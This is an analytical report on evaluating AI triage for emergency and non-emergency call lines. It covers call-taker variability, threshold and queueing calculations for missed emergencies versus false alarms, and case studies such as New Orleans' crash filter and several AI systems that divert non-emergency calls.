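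Police calls are harder to score, since there is often no later diagnosis to compare with the call-taker's judgement, but researchers can still measure how much call-takers differ. In *Lights and Sirens*, Gillooly (2022) studied 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults at a dispatch centre in southeast Michigan. Calls reached call-takers more or less at random, so large differences in the priorities they assigned should reflect the call-takers rather than the calls. Some call-takers gave a high priority to the same types of calls significantly more often than others did.

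When a call got a high priority because of who happened to answer it, officers at the scene were about three times as likely to rate it high priority themselves. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024), a US think tank, puts the effect of the 31 call-takers' leanings at sixfold for mental health calls and twofold for assaults. It suggests telling "alarmist" call-takers how they compare with their peers, but warns that those who routinely underestimate risk matter just as much.

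This makes officers' ratings a poor reference standard for an AI. An officer who arrives expecting danger may see it, so software trained on those ratings would partly learn the call-takers' habits. It would also apply those habits to every call, whereas human call-takers vary, with some alarmist and others unusually relaxed.

A call-taker can also add risk that the caller never reported. *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public* (Gillooly, 2020) found that the call-taker made an uncertain report sound more serious in the call that led to the arrest of the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr. at his own home. Stricter rules may not solve the problem. The American Society of Criminology's *Study on Two U.S. Cities’ Alternative Non-Police Response to 911 Programs* (2026), which drew on interviews and observations of staff in San Francisco and Denver, found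 that rigid protocols were poorly suited to ambiguous street crises. Some call-takers invented workarounds to avoid sending the police, and others sent them out of habit.

### Differences between call-takers and between callers

Experience seems to matter in medical calls, partly because call-takers get so little practice. In the English study, cardiac arrests made up fewer than one in 200 ambulance dispatches. *Telephone-assisted CPR* cites Finnish research in which 22% of patients survived to leave hospital if their call-taker handled fewer than four CPR calls a year, compared with over 38% for more experienced call-takers. Even in a simulation, six Spanish call-takers took between 50 seconds and 3 minutes 48 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest, according to *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment*.

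Training can improve recognition. Drennan and colleagues describe a Norwegian programme of teaching, simulation and feedback after which recognition rose from 89% to 95%, and call-takers misinterpreted agonal breathing in 10% of cases, down from 25%. In a randomised trial of 157 American call-takers, those who had simulation training recognised the need for CPR in 68% of the more difficult test calls, compared with 53% for the other call-takers. A centre considering buying an AI to raise its recognition rate should compare it with what good training would achieve.

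Recognition also varies between groups. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found that call-takers are less likely to recognise a cardiac arrest when the caller has limited English. An Australian study in their review found delays at every step with these callers, including getting the address. Recognition was also worse for younger children and, in Taiwan, for patients from poorer areas. In the English study, the odds of recognition were 60% lower for women than for men after adjustment for age and the symptoms described, although this estimate is based on only 184 patients. An AI could match the human average and still do worse than call-takers for one of these groups, so the two should be compared separately for each group.

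### What the recognition rates leave out

Although an emergency centre has failed callers who hang up before anyone answers, recognition rates leave them out because there is no conversation to assess. Hardeland and colleagues also excluded interrupted calls and calls in which the caller couldn't get to the patient.

Registry data may overstate how often call-takers recognise cardiac arrests. The Scandinavian registries include a patient only if a bystander or the crew attempted CPR, so an arrest may be left out if the call-taker misses it and the crew finds the patient beyond help. A patient who only fainted but received CPR on the call-taker's instructions could also be counted as a recognised arrest.

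Most studies also leave out patients who were alive when the call began and whose hearts stopped before they reached hospital. In 2021, Kirby and colleagues found no eligible study of these patients. Kirby, Voss and colleagues have since examined 38 calls about such patients in *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (2024). A fast ambulance could prevent the arrest, or at least put a crew beside the patient when it happens.

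Little is known about how fatigue affects call-takers' recognition of emergencies. American call-takers typically work 10-to-12-hour shifts and may be too busy to get a sandwich, according to MindSite News' *911 Call-Takers Are Demoralized, Overwhelmed and Dealing With Their Own Mental Health* (2023). NCJA's *understaffed 911 centers struggle amid increasing job demands* reports a survey in which about four in five 911 professionals said they regularly dealt with burnout and anxiety. The 2021 review does not list fatigue among the causes of missed cardiac arrests, most likely because researchers have rarely measured it. A centre could check for an effect by comparing recognition in the first and last hours of a shift. If recognition drops sharply, the whole-day average would be too high a standard for an AI that works only at four in the morning.

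For most other emergencies, nobody can calculate a rate like the one for cardiac arrest. An overdose, partner violence or a child's serious infection may appear in hospital or police records, but someone has to link those records to the call, and they omit cases that never reached a hospital or the police. Good results on cardiac arrest are weak evidence of how well a call-taker or an AI would handle these calls.

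### When the alternative is a long wait

An AI system should be compared with what the caller would get without it. For a system that advises call-takers, that means the same call-takers working without it, and for one that answers calls itself, it means whatever would otherwise happen at that hour, which may be the call going unanswered.

Suppose that call-takers recognise 80% of cardiac arrests and an AI recognises 70%, equally fast once the conversation starts (these numbers are invented). If a caller reaches a person immediately, the person is better. But if each minute of waiting cuts the chance of survival by a tenth, recognising 80% of arrests after a wait of *w* minutes saves as many lives as recognising 80% × 0.9^*w* immediately. This falls to 70% at about 1.3 minutes, so if the wait for a person is longer than that, an AI that answers immediately would save more lives.

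This calculation is crude because it assumes that the AI can coach a frightened caller through CPR as well as a person can, and it ignores false alarms. It also treats the AI and the call-taker as alternatives, when a caller could talk to the AI while keeping a place in the queue. The call-taker might then still catch what the AI missed, and the AI could do serious harm mainly by persuading someone to hang up or moving them down the queue.

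Callers to emergency lines don't usually wait that long. English ambulance services pick up in about three seconds on average, so an AI that answered every 999 call would have to do as well as a call-taker who was available almost immediately. Comparing an AI with waiting makes more sense for New Orleans, where the filter for calls near a crash runs only when every call-taker is busy, and for non-emergency lines, which staff answer after the 911 calls. A centre needs its own hourly figures for waiting times and hang-ups to know which comparison applies, because a good daily average can hide very long waits on a Saturday night.

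A centre also can't shorten long waits quickly by hiring. Los Angeles police expected the 28 call-takers they hired in 2024 to be fully qualified only by the end of 2025 (LAPD, *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times*, 2025). But another centre may have a free call-taker. When Stockholm's centre is busy, its emergency calls go automatically to free call-takers in other centres across Sweden. A centre that could do the same should compare its AI with a call-taker in another city before comparing it with an unanswered call.

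## Balancing missed emergencies against false alarms

A centre can make almost any triage system catch more emergencies by having it escalate on weaker evidence, but this also causes more false alarms, which take up call-takers and ambulances that other callers need. How far the centre should lower the threshold for escalation depends mainly on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless escalation.

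### The rule for a single call

Suppose a man rings a non-emergency line about a noisy neighbour and mentions that he feels faint. The AI estimates the probability of an emergency at *p*, and must either escalate the call or carry on. Let *c* be the cost of a needless escalation and *m* the cost of a miss. Escalating wastes *c* if nothing is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*. Carrying on costs *m* if something is wrong, so its expected cost is *p* × *m*. Escalating is therefore better when

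*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to *p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless escalation, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The AI should then escalate even when it is 99.8% sure the man is fine.

*m* counts only the harm that escalating would have prevented, so it is easy to overstate. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from ovarian cancer. It assigns a harm of 95 to a missed cancer, 15 to a detected one (some patients die or suffer serious complications anyway) and 5 to an unneeded operation. So *m* is 80 rather than 95, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. In cardiac arrest the correction is much larger. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) gives an estimated survival of 49% with immediate resuscitation and 22%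 after a four-minute delay. On those figures, overlooking an arrest for four minutes loses about a quarter of a life on average.

The formula also converts a threshold into a judgment of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a vendor who ships an emergency detector with a 50% threshold has assumed that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Wynants and colleagues warn that developers make this assumption whenever they pick the threshold that classifies the most cases correctly.

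The rule only works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in 1,000 of the calls scored at 0.1% are emergencies. If the true figure is one in 100, the AI will keep calls it should have escalated, even if the threshold was chosen carefully.

The AI can also ask another question before it decides. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for doctors, one for when to start testing and a higher one for when to treat without further tests. On the phone, the test may be as quick as asking whether the patient has chest pain. The same logic applies to thresholds for deferring to a human.

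### Why most alarms are false

The table uses a hypothetical line with 10,000 calls, 200 of them emergencies. It compares two settings of an AI with escalating nothing and escalating everything. The last two columns add up the harm from missed emergencies and needless escalations, counting each needless escalation as one unit.

| Setting | Missed emergencies | Needless escalations | Positive predictive value | Total cost if a miss is 100 times worse | Total cost if a miss is 1,000 times worse |
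|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate nothing | 200 | 0 | – | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 10 | 490 | 28% | 1,490 | 10,490 |
| 99% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 2 | 1,960 | 9% | 2,160 | 3,960 |
| Escalate everything | 0 | 9,800 | 2% | 9,800 | 9,800 |

Moving from the second row to the third catches eight more emergencies and adds 1,470 needless escalations, or about 184 for each additional emergency caught. The more sensitive setting is therefore better only if missing an emergency is more than about 184 times as bad as escalating a call needlessly.

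If a miss on this line is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system with 95% on both measures is worse than having call-takers answer every call. It keeps 9,320 calls, 10 of which are emergencies, so their average risk is 0.107%, just above the threshold. Overall accuracy is even less helpful than those two measures, since a system that escalates nothing is right about 98% of these calls.

The positive predictive value, the share of escalations that are real emergencies, depends heavily on how rare emergencies are. With 95% sensitivity and specificity, 83% of escalations would be real if 2,000 of the 10,000 calls were emergencies, but fewer than 4% would be if only 20 were. A predictive value that a vendor measured on a 911 line therefore won't hold on a line for reporting potholes. Even on Copenhagen's emergency line, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital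 Cardiac Arrest* kept only 654 of 5,242 randomised alerts after exclusions, which included calls with no match in the cardiac arrest registry.

### The cost of a false alarm when lines are busy

So far *c* has been a fixed number, but a needless escalation costs much more when call-takers are nearly all occupied. The Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres, shows how much. Let *N* be the number of call-takers, *T* the mean call length and *a* the load, which is the number of calls arriving per minute times *T*. The chance *P* that a caller finds everyone busy is *A* / (*A* + *B*), where

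*A* = (*a*^*N* / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *a*) and *B* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*N*−1) / (*N*−1)!

The mean wait is then *P* × *T* / (*N* − *a*). With five call-takers, three-minute calls and 80 calls an hour, the load is 4, *P* is 55% and the mean wait is about 1.7 minutes. At 90 calls an hour, the load is 4.5, *P* is 76% and the mean wait is about 4.6 minutes. At 95 calls an hour, the mean wait is over 10 minutes, and at 100 the queue grows without limit.

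The formula assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), that callers wait their turn and that nobody hangs up. Real centres break all of these assumptions. A motorway crash brings calls in bursts, which makes waits longer, while callers who give up make waits shorter only because they leave the queue unanswered.

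Each extra call adds about 3 minutes to the total waiting time of all callers when a centre goes from 60 to 70 calls an hour, and about 28 minutes when it goes from 80 to 90. If waiting were the only harm from a needless escalation, *c* would be about nine times higher in the busier centre, and a threshold of 0.1% would rise to 0.9%.

Suppose the 10,000 calls in the table arrive over a week, and the five call-takers already handle 80 calls an hour. The more sensitive setting sends them nearly nine more an hour, which raises the mean wait from 1.7 to 3.9 minutes. It catches eight more emergencies a week. But if one in 50 of the call-takers' other calls is an emergency, about 270 people with emergencies wait two minutes longer on average that week.

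A centre can avoid most of this delay by answering likely emergencies first. In *Analyzing the Process of Screening Calls for Emergency Service*, Stevenson and Willemain (1974) derived the effect of such "priority screening". It cuts the average emergency's wait to (1 − *rq*) / (1 − *rs*) of its original length, where *r* is the share of capacity in use, *q* the share of emergencies that the screener flags and *s* the share of all calls flagged. Their formula was for ambulances, but it also applies to call-takers.

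At 90 calls an hour, with one call in 50 an emergency, the average emergency would wait 42 seconds with the 95%/95% system and 37 seconds with the 99%/80% system, instead of 4.6 minutes. An emergency the AI missed would wait about 5 or 6 minutes, which is bad but much better than never reaching a person. So the threshold matters far less when the AI only orders the queue than when it decides who gets into it.

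Stevenson and Willemain also studied "loss screening", in which calls a screener turns down get a lesser service. They found that this can reduce an agency's unnecessary work but make its service to true emergencies worse. In their example, half the calls are emergencies and there is just enough work to keep every ambulance occupied. A screener who misses 20% of emergencies and lets through 20% of other calls helps emergency patients if there is one ambulance, but harms them if ten ambulances share ten times as many calls. Screening helps less in a larger fleet because an ambulance is more often free. A filter that helped callers in a small county may therefore not help those in a big city.

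### How much harm missed emergencies do

The clearest evidence comes from a Danish study, *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* (Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues, 2014), which identified 94,488 callers to the emergency number whom call-takers had not rated highly urgent. Of these, 192 died the same day. Forty of the deaths had too little information to review. Three outside anaesthetists examined the records and recordings for the other 152 and judged none definitely preventable and 18 potentially preventable, or one for every 5,249 callers.

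Sending an ambulance with sirens to all of these callers would therefore have meant more than 5,000 such responses for each death it might have prevented. A service that chooses not to do this has limited how many such responses it will accept for each death they might prevent, whether or not that limit is written down.

In 13 of the 18 cases, however, the call-taker had not used the dispatch protocol or had used it wrongly. One man had found his mother on the floor and said twice that she had severe difficulty breathing. The call-taker coded the call as a possible fracture, and she was in cardiac arrest when the crew arrived. The call-taker could have sent help faster, without changing the threshold, by making better use of what the caller had already said.

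The Danish figure probably underestimates total harm, because it omits later deaths and people who survived with a disability. Andersen and colleagues also cite a Finnish review of deaths among lower-priority patients, in which reviewers judged 1.3% preventable and 32.9% potentially avoidable. They could not tell whether the Finnish reviewers had used the same definitions.

Researchers disagree about whether under-triage worsens outcomes in general. Dami and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had demonstrated any effect, while *Prehospital triage of patients diagnosed with perforated peptic ulcer*, a Danish study from 2018, describes under-triage as associated with higher mortality. This association is weak evidence of harm, because the patients call-takers miss differ from those they recognise. The lack of a demonstrated average effect is not very reassuring either, because a few minutes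 can make a very large difference to some patients even though they make none to most.

### How much harm needless escalations do

Over-triage is harder to study because the person harmed is usually a different patient, whose ambulance was on another call. *Using machine learning to assess the extent of busy ambulances* (Næss, Krüger and colleagues, 2024) measured part of this effect in 216,787 acute incidents in Central Norway. It estimated the chance that the ambulance likely to respond was already out, then compared incidents in the same neighbourhood and year. Each 10-percentage-point increase in that chance was associated with a delay of 0.60 minutes. The delay was 0.30 minutes in urban areas, 0.81 in rural areas and 1.20 where only one ambulance was likely to respond.

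Næss and colleagues found that busy ambulances added 1.61 minutes to the average response. That is an upper limit on the delay from over-triage, because many of those ambulances were out on necessary work. The researchers had no data on patients, so they couldn't tell whether the delay harmed anyone.

Sending an ambulance urgently also has risks. *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke* reports that the rate of ambulance crashes more than doubles with lights and sirens, and cites earlier studies finding that they save only a little time. Nicoletta and colleagues report that urgent calls in Quebec interrupt crews' breaks, keep them working past the end of their shifts, and can leave a region with no ambulance.

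False alarms mostly burden ambulance services. If an AI on a non-emergency line needlessly passes a call to a call-taker, who sends nobody, the centre loses only a few minutes of the call-taker's time. A centre therefore needs at least two values of *c*, with a much lower one for passing a call to a human than for sending an ambulance with sirens. The AI can pass calls on very readily if a person still decides whether to send an ambulance.

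### Who should set the cost ratio

People often set the trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms without meaning to. When six volunteer dispatchers judged the same cases in *Machine Learning–Based Text Analysis to Predict Severely Injured Patients*, three had high specificity and low sensitivity, while the other three were more balanced. Language models differ in a similar way. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well they judge medical urgency, Gemini 2.5 Pro under-triaged least but over-triaged a good deal, and GPT-5-mini did the reverse. Newer models have replaced both, but a centre that switches models may still change its trade-off without anyone deciding to.

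Developers can also copy the ratio from current practice. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*, trained a model on Singapore's emergency calls. They adjusted the extra weight given to critical cases until the model under-triaged about as often as the call-takers did. On calls held back for testing, over-triage fell from 45.7% of cases to 31.1%, but under-triage rose from 6.7% to 8.1%.

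Wang and colleagues call this a similar level of under-triage. But the model under-triaged about one more case for every 10 over-triaged cases it avoided, so it is better than the call-takers only if an under-triaged case is less than about 10 times as bad as an over-triaged one. Singapore's service handles more than 190,000 calls a year, and at that volume the model would under-triage roughly 2,700 more cases.

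Quebec leaves the choice to a provincial committee of experts, which changed the priority of 126 codes in June 2023, raising 102 of them. Between 2022 and 2023, sensitivity rose from 94.4% to 95.5% and specificity fell from 25.6% to 22.6%. With about one patient in five truly urgent, that means roughly 11 more needless urgent responses for each additional urgent patient recognised. The committee may think this tradeoff is worthwhile, and it probably is for some codes, but it would be easier to judge if the committee had published its target ratio.

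There is no accepted standard to borrow for balancing missed emergencies against false alarms. *Dispatch accuracy of physician-staffed emergency medical services in trauma care* quotes the American College of Surgeons' limits for trauma, which are under-triage below 5% and over-triage of 25% to 35%. Those limits were designed for injured patients and don't carry over to the hypothetical line above, where one call in 50 is an emergency. If over-triage means the share of alarms that are false, a system with 95% sensitivity on that line would need a specificity of about 99% to stay under 35%.

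The public authority responsible for the emergency service seems best placed to set the ratio, because it answers both for callers whose emergencies the AI misses and for callers left waiting in the queue. A vendor sees mainly its own product's results, and a call centre benefits from a lower workload, as Stevenson and Willemain pointed out. The authority needs clinicians to estimate the harms, but Wynants and colleagues note that doctors tend to value these differently from patients, and that patients' values matter more. The ratio should also reflect local conditions. *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints*, from South Africa, argues that overuse of ambulances does more harm in low- and middle-income countries, which would justify a higher *c* there.

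Few people can say how many times worse a missed stroke is than a wasted transfer. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for upper and lower bounds on how many false positives someone would accept to find one true case. If a panel answered between 100 and 1,000, a centre could test its AI across that whole range. In the invented example, the range includes values on both sides of 184, so the choice of setting would depend on which side the panel settled on.

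### Different conditions and different hours

The acceptable ratio of false alarms to missed emergencies should differ by condition, because some conditions get worse much faster than others. *Operation of an ambulance fleet under uncertainty* (2022) cites a 1999 British analysis which found that the benefits of dispatching by type of emergency outweighed the harm from misclassification. In Quebec, 19 of 107 low-priority allergic reactions (18%) turned out to be urgent, compared with 15 of 1,158 low-priority back-pain cases (1%). The numbers are small, but a severe allergic reaction can kill within minutes, so ideally fewer urgent cases would be missed among allergic reactions than among back-pain cases. Nilsbakken and colleagues found that transport injuries accounted for most of the needless high-priority responses in their Norwegian trauma data, so they are an obvious candidate for a higher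 threshold.

The AI often doesn't know which condition it is dealing with. Call-takers had recorded an "unclear problem" in 7 of the 18 potentially preventable Danish deaths. In such cases the AI can multiply the probability of each condition by its own *m*, add up the results, and escalate if the total exceeds *c* times the probability that nothing is wrong. Suppose a patient has a 0.04% chance of a cardiac arrest, where a miss is 2,000 times as bad as a needless escalation, and a 1% chance of a serious infection, where it is 30 times as bad. If a needless escalation counts as 1, the risks are 0.8 and 0.3. Neither alone reaches the threshold of about 0.99, but their total of 1.1 does, so the AI should escalate.

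Varying the ratio by time of day is harder to defend, because two people with the same symptoms would get different treatment if one of them rang at a busy time. There are still reasons to do it. Næss and colleagues put the chance of an ambulance being busy at 12% between 7 and 8 in the morning and 33% between 2 and 3 in the afternoon, and Stevenson and Willemain found that the best screening rule becomes stricter as demand rises. Escalating a cardiac arrest also achieves much less when the call joins a queue of nearly five minutes than when a call-taker is free.

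A centre that varies its threshold should at least base it on the actual length of the queue rather than the time of day, and should never raise it for conditions that kill within minutes. Before raising it for other conditions, the centre should move likely emergencies to the front of the queue, which removes most of the reason for raising it. Dispatchers can also allow for errors in the codes when they choose which ambulance to send. *A model for optimally dispatching ambulances to emergency calls with classification errors* (McLay and Mayorga, 2013) treats this problem mathematically.

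Two Swedish dispatch centres have tried using AI to rank patients instead of applying a fixed threshold. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of 1,245 situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting for the next free ambulance. The AI marked the patient it rated most at risk, and staff decided where to send the ambulance. It went first to the sickest patient, as judged by vital signs taken later, in 68.3% of cases with the AI and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%.

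The result is borderline, and Spangler and colleagues say that changing the random seed used to fill in missing data can make it non-significant. The design is still attractive because ranking patients doesn't require deciding how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one missed emergency. The centres could try it fairly safely because they typically keep an ambulance back for top-priority calls, so a wrong ranking delayed only patients whom a nurse had already judged able to wait.

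## Choosing which calls an AI may answer alone

The relative harm of each possible error guides what an AI should do with a single call. Before that, the centre has to decide which types of call the AI may finish without a human, such as a question about a towed car or the tenth report of the same crash. This decision doesn't apply to prompts that a call-taker reads, such as Seattle's for its nurse line, because a person is already on the call.

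### Four tests for a call type

An AI is suited to answering a type of call alone if such calls rarely turn out to be emergencies, a miss would do little harm, someone can check the answer, and the caller can quickly reach a human when the AI can't handle the call.

Power cuts show how the first two tests work together. About 600 people once rang a non-emergency line within two hours to report a power cut, according to the Independent Tribune. One of them depended on a medical device that had stopped working, and the AI connected that caller to a 911 operator. This account comes from the head of Aurelian, which makes the AI. Other emergencies among the 600 calls may have gone unnoticed, so one in 600 is a minimum.

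That is 0.17%, which is above the 0.1% threshold that applies when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless escalation. A recorded message that closed every power-cut call would therefore be a mistake, but an AI that listens for emergencies can do better. If *h* is the share of hidden emergencies and *s* is the AI's sensitivity, then about *h* × (1 − *s*) of the calls it closes are emergencies. With *h* at one in 600, a sensitivity of just over 40% brings the risk below 0.1%. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the AI needs a sensitivity of about 94%.

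A centre can estimate *h* from past calls, but it needs a lot of them. SNO911 (2026), a call centre in Washington state, sent Aurelian 1,000 recent non-emergency calls so the company could build the system around them. That is plenty for finding the common types of call, but an emergency that occurs once in 1,000 calls has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample that size.

Callers can easily check some answers, such as where a towed car is, by going to look. Reports that need a response are harder to check. GovTech (2026) reports that Anoka County, Minnesota, plans to have an employee review every call its AI handles before anyone notifies responders. This should catch garbled reports, but responders won't be notified until the employee has reviewed the call.

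The last test depends on staffing. Oneida County (2026), in New York state, promises that its AI will transfer emergencies to a 911 call-taker immediately, and its staff still monitor the non-emergency line. If every call-taker in a centre is busy, a caller who is transferred immediately still has to wait in another queue.

Fairfax County (2025), in Virginia, began with a test limited to calls that needed no police, fire or ambulance response. More than 30% of the calls to its non-emergency line in 2024 were simple questions or requests for information, so the AI still had many calls it could handle. However, nobody knows whether a call needs responders until the caller has explained it, so the AI has to answer some calls that turn out to be outside its scope.

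### The crash filter in New Orleans

New Orleans avoids most of this problem by using facts that the centre has before anyone speaks. Its 911 centre gets 20 or more calls about each car crash, as its director, Karl Fasold, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. Someone ringing about a heart attack then waits behind all of them. Since autumn 2023 the centre has used Carbyne's crash filter, which works as follows according to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a statement from the authority that runs the centre:

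1. Someone reports a crash, and the centre notifies responders.
2. Another call comes in from within 200 metres of that crash while every call-taker is busy. If a call-taker is free, a person answers as usual.
3. The AI tells the caller that this is New Orleans 911 and asks whether the call is about the accident at that location.
4. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human.
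5. After a "yes", the AI explains that 911 knows about the crash. Callers who were involved or have more information should stay on the line, and the others may hang up.

OPCD told Fox News that the AI can't end a call, send responders or decide how urgent the call is. If it can't understand the caller, the call goes back to a human or the queue.

The rule does well on the first test, since most people who call from beside a reported crash are calling about that crash. It does badly on reaching a human because it runs only when no human is free to answer, though without it the caller would still be waiting. The rule could fail in three difficult cases.

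Suppose a driver calls about an injured motorcyclist 150 metres beyond a reported crash. The AI asks whether the call is about the crash at the reported location, and a driver who doesn't know the street may well say "yes" and hang up. If every caller makes the same mistake, the motorcyclist gets no help. The AI could reduce this risk by describing the known crash, for example as two cars at a junction.

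A wider radius makes the mistake more likely. *Charleston County 911 enhances response efficiency with new call triage system* (Who's On The Move, 2026) describes a similar filter that the South Carolina county began testing on its 911 line in April 2026. The filter starts when several calls come from within a half-mile radius in 10 minutes, an area about 16 times as large as the one in New Orleans. The published description also does not include the condition that all call-takers be busy. If the filter works without that condition, someone having a heart attack half a mile from a crash could reach a machine while a call-taker is free.

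Suppose a caller answers, "Yes, and there's smoke coming from the car." OPCD's wording suggests that this answer returns the caller to the queue, since it is more than a "yes". If the software detects only the word "yes", the caller has to decide whether to stay on the line, which is hard without knowing what earlier callers reported. It would be safer for the AI to ask whether anyone is trapped or anything is burning.

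The third caller is a driver with a head injury who says "yes" to confirm the crash, hears that callers may hang up, and hangs up. Staff ring back people who hang up while waiting for a human, but Fasold told Audacy that a caller who has confirmed the crash no longer counts as an abandoned call, so staff don't have to ring back. The filter has therefore removed a protection that this driver would have had if the phone had kept ringing. A text message asking the driver to reply if anyone needs help would restore some of that protection with little effort.

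OPCD reviewed every call that the filter handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* counts more than 3,500 "events" in a 90-day period. If OPCD reviewed about 3,500 calls, finding no errors would make it very likely that the true error rate was below about one in 1,200. This is encouraging, but the review could have missed some errors, because a reviewer who hears a plain "yes" can't tell if the caller meant a different crash.

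The reported savings are harder to assess. Carbyne reports that redundant calls fell by over 30% among the calls the filter triaged, and that distressed callers got an answer up to 40 seconds sooner on average. It expects the filter to handle 6 of every 20 calls about a crash, saving up to 16 minutes. Fasold estimates that the filter saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day. Carbyne's figures imply up to 10 hours a day if the events it counts are crashes, but only about half an hour if they are single calls. No independent study has established how much time the filter saves.

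The clearest documented error came during the truck attack on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day 2025. GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* reports that the AI answered the first two 911 calls before routing them to a human, and that the centre classified the attack as a hit-and-run for roughly 20 seconds. This is hard to reconcile with the published rule that the AI should answer only after someone has reported a crash. The first two calls could have reached it only if another crash nearby was already on record, or if the rule worked differently that night. A human might also have taken the first reports for a hit-and-run. Still, the attack fell well outside the three months in which OPCD checked every call.

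Press coverage in August 2026 added to the confusion. The original version of the Shreveport Times article, Tyler's *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), did not mention the 200 metres or the busy call-takers. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) reports that the New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar stories. The Shreveport Times' parent company corrected the article and its headline on 10 August, and the newspaper apologised the next day, according to OPCD's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026). The centre doesn't explicitly tell callers they are talking to an AI, which probably made the story easier to believe.

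*New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI risks, classes the filter as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported actual harm.

### What AI closes on non-emergency lines

On most non-emergency lines the AI has no reported crash to compare the call with, so it relies on what the caller says. Arlington County, Virginia, has published the fullest account, *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, written by its operations manager, Kane. For about 30 days, Amazon software only asked callers why they were calling. The county then grouped the answers and built a separate script for each common reason, starting with storm damage. The AI asks the caller to confirm the reason, offers to text a link to the right web page, and disconnects. A caller who says "no" goes to a call-taker,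 and callers can opt out at several other points.

Towing enquiries are close to ideal for an AI to answer alone, because little can go wrong and the caller can check the answer. Storm damage is riskier, since a fallen tree may have landed on an occupied car. The county's administrative calls fell by 22,167 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024, or roughly 17% if the 2022 calls were spread evenly over the year. Kane does not report how many of the diverted calls were emergencies.

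Charleston County (2023) announced that it had fully automated its non-emergency line, which receives about 210,000 calls a year. Classic Country 98.5's *Non-emergency number introduced in Charleston County* (2023) includes a demonstration in which the AI, called Matthew, suggests that callers say things like "animal control" or "check the welfare". These requests should not be in the same category, because a welfare check means asking someone to go and see whether a person is all right, and sometimes the person is not. The county passes the request to the appropriate agency, but a call-taker would also ask why the caller was worried.

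Charleston's published results cover animal-control calls, the easier request. Between 22 May and 16 August 2023, the county's online form handled 660 of 1,346 such calls, according to its director in Mammoth Times. That is 49%, although the director put it at about 40%. The county has since bought a newer call-handling system from Carbyne and was still quantifying that system's results in June 2025, according to Moore (2025) in *Fire Technology*.

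In Lake County, Indiana, an AI called AVA took more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. An assistant of the same name in Clark County, Washington, transfers any caller who describes an emergency, along with the details it has already collected, as CRESA's *Meet AVA* explains. Lake County has reported only its call volume, not the number of such transfers, so its figure shows little beyond how busy the AI was.

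British police began introducing AI on their non-emergency number, 101, on 18 August 2026. According to Cumbria Police, it identifies calls meant for other organisations and redirects them before the caller joins a police queue. About 4 million of the 20 million calls a year are meant for other organisations, and Police Professional's *AI system to cut 101 waits by diverting millions of non-police calls* (2026) lists councils, the NHS 111 line and the power-cut helpline among the destinations. Redirecting a call is safer than ending it, because the caller reaches another service. But the AI may redirect a call that needs the police, such as a noise complaint to the council when the noise is someone being beaten next door.

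Baldock (2026) reports in *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls* that the Home Office expects to save up to £8.5 million a year. That is about £2 for each misdirected call, so a few serious misses would outweigh the savings.

| Line | What the AI may close | What goes to a human | Published result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans 911 | Repeat reports of a known crash | Any answer but "yes"; all calls when a call-taker is free | No errors found in three months | OPCD, to Fox News |
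| Arlington non-emergency | Storm, towing and graffiti enquiries | Callers who say "no" or opt out | 74,601 uses of the scripts in under nine months | Kane, for the county |
| Charleston non-emergency | Routine reports, including welfare checks | 911 calls, apart from repeat crash reports | 660 of 1,346 animal-control calls moved online | County director, in Mammoth Times |
| Lake County non-emergency | Non-emergency calls | 911 calls | Over 35,000 calls taken | CBS News |
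| UK police 101 | Calls meant for other services; nuisance calls | Police matters | Forecast saving only | Home Office, in Baldock |

Elsewhere, centres and vendors mostly publish the share of calls that the AI handles. CISA reports up to 40% of administrative calls in Jefferson County, Colorado, and SNO911 reports 75% to 80% of non-emergency calls in Grant County, Washington. In *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*, FOX 35 Orlando cites information from Aurelian and the sheriff's office that 98.5% of non-emergency reports in the Florida county were "resolved".

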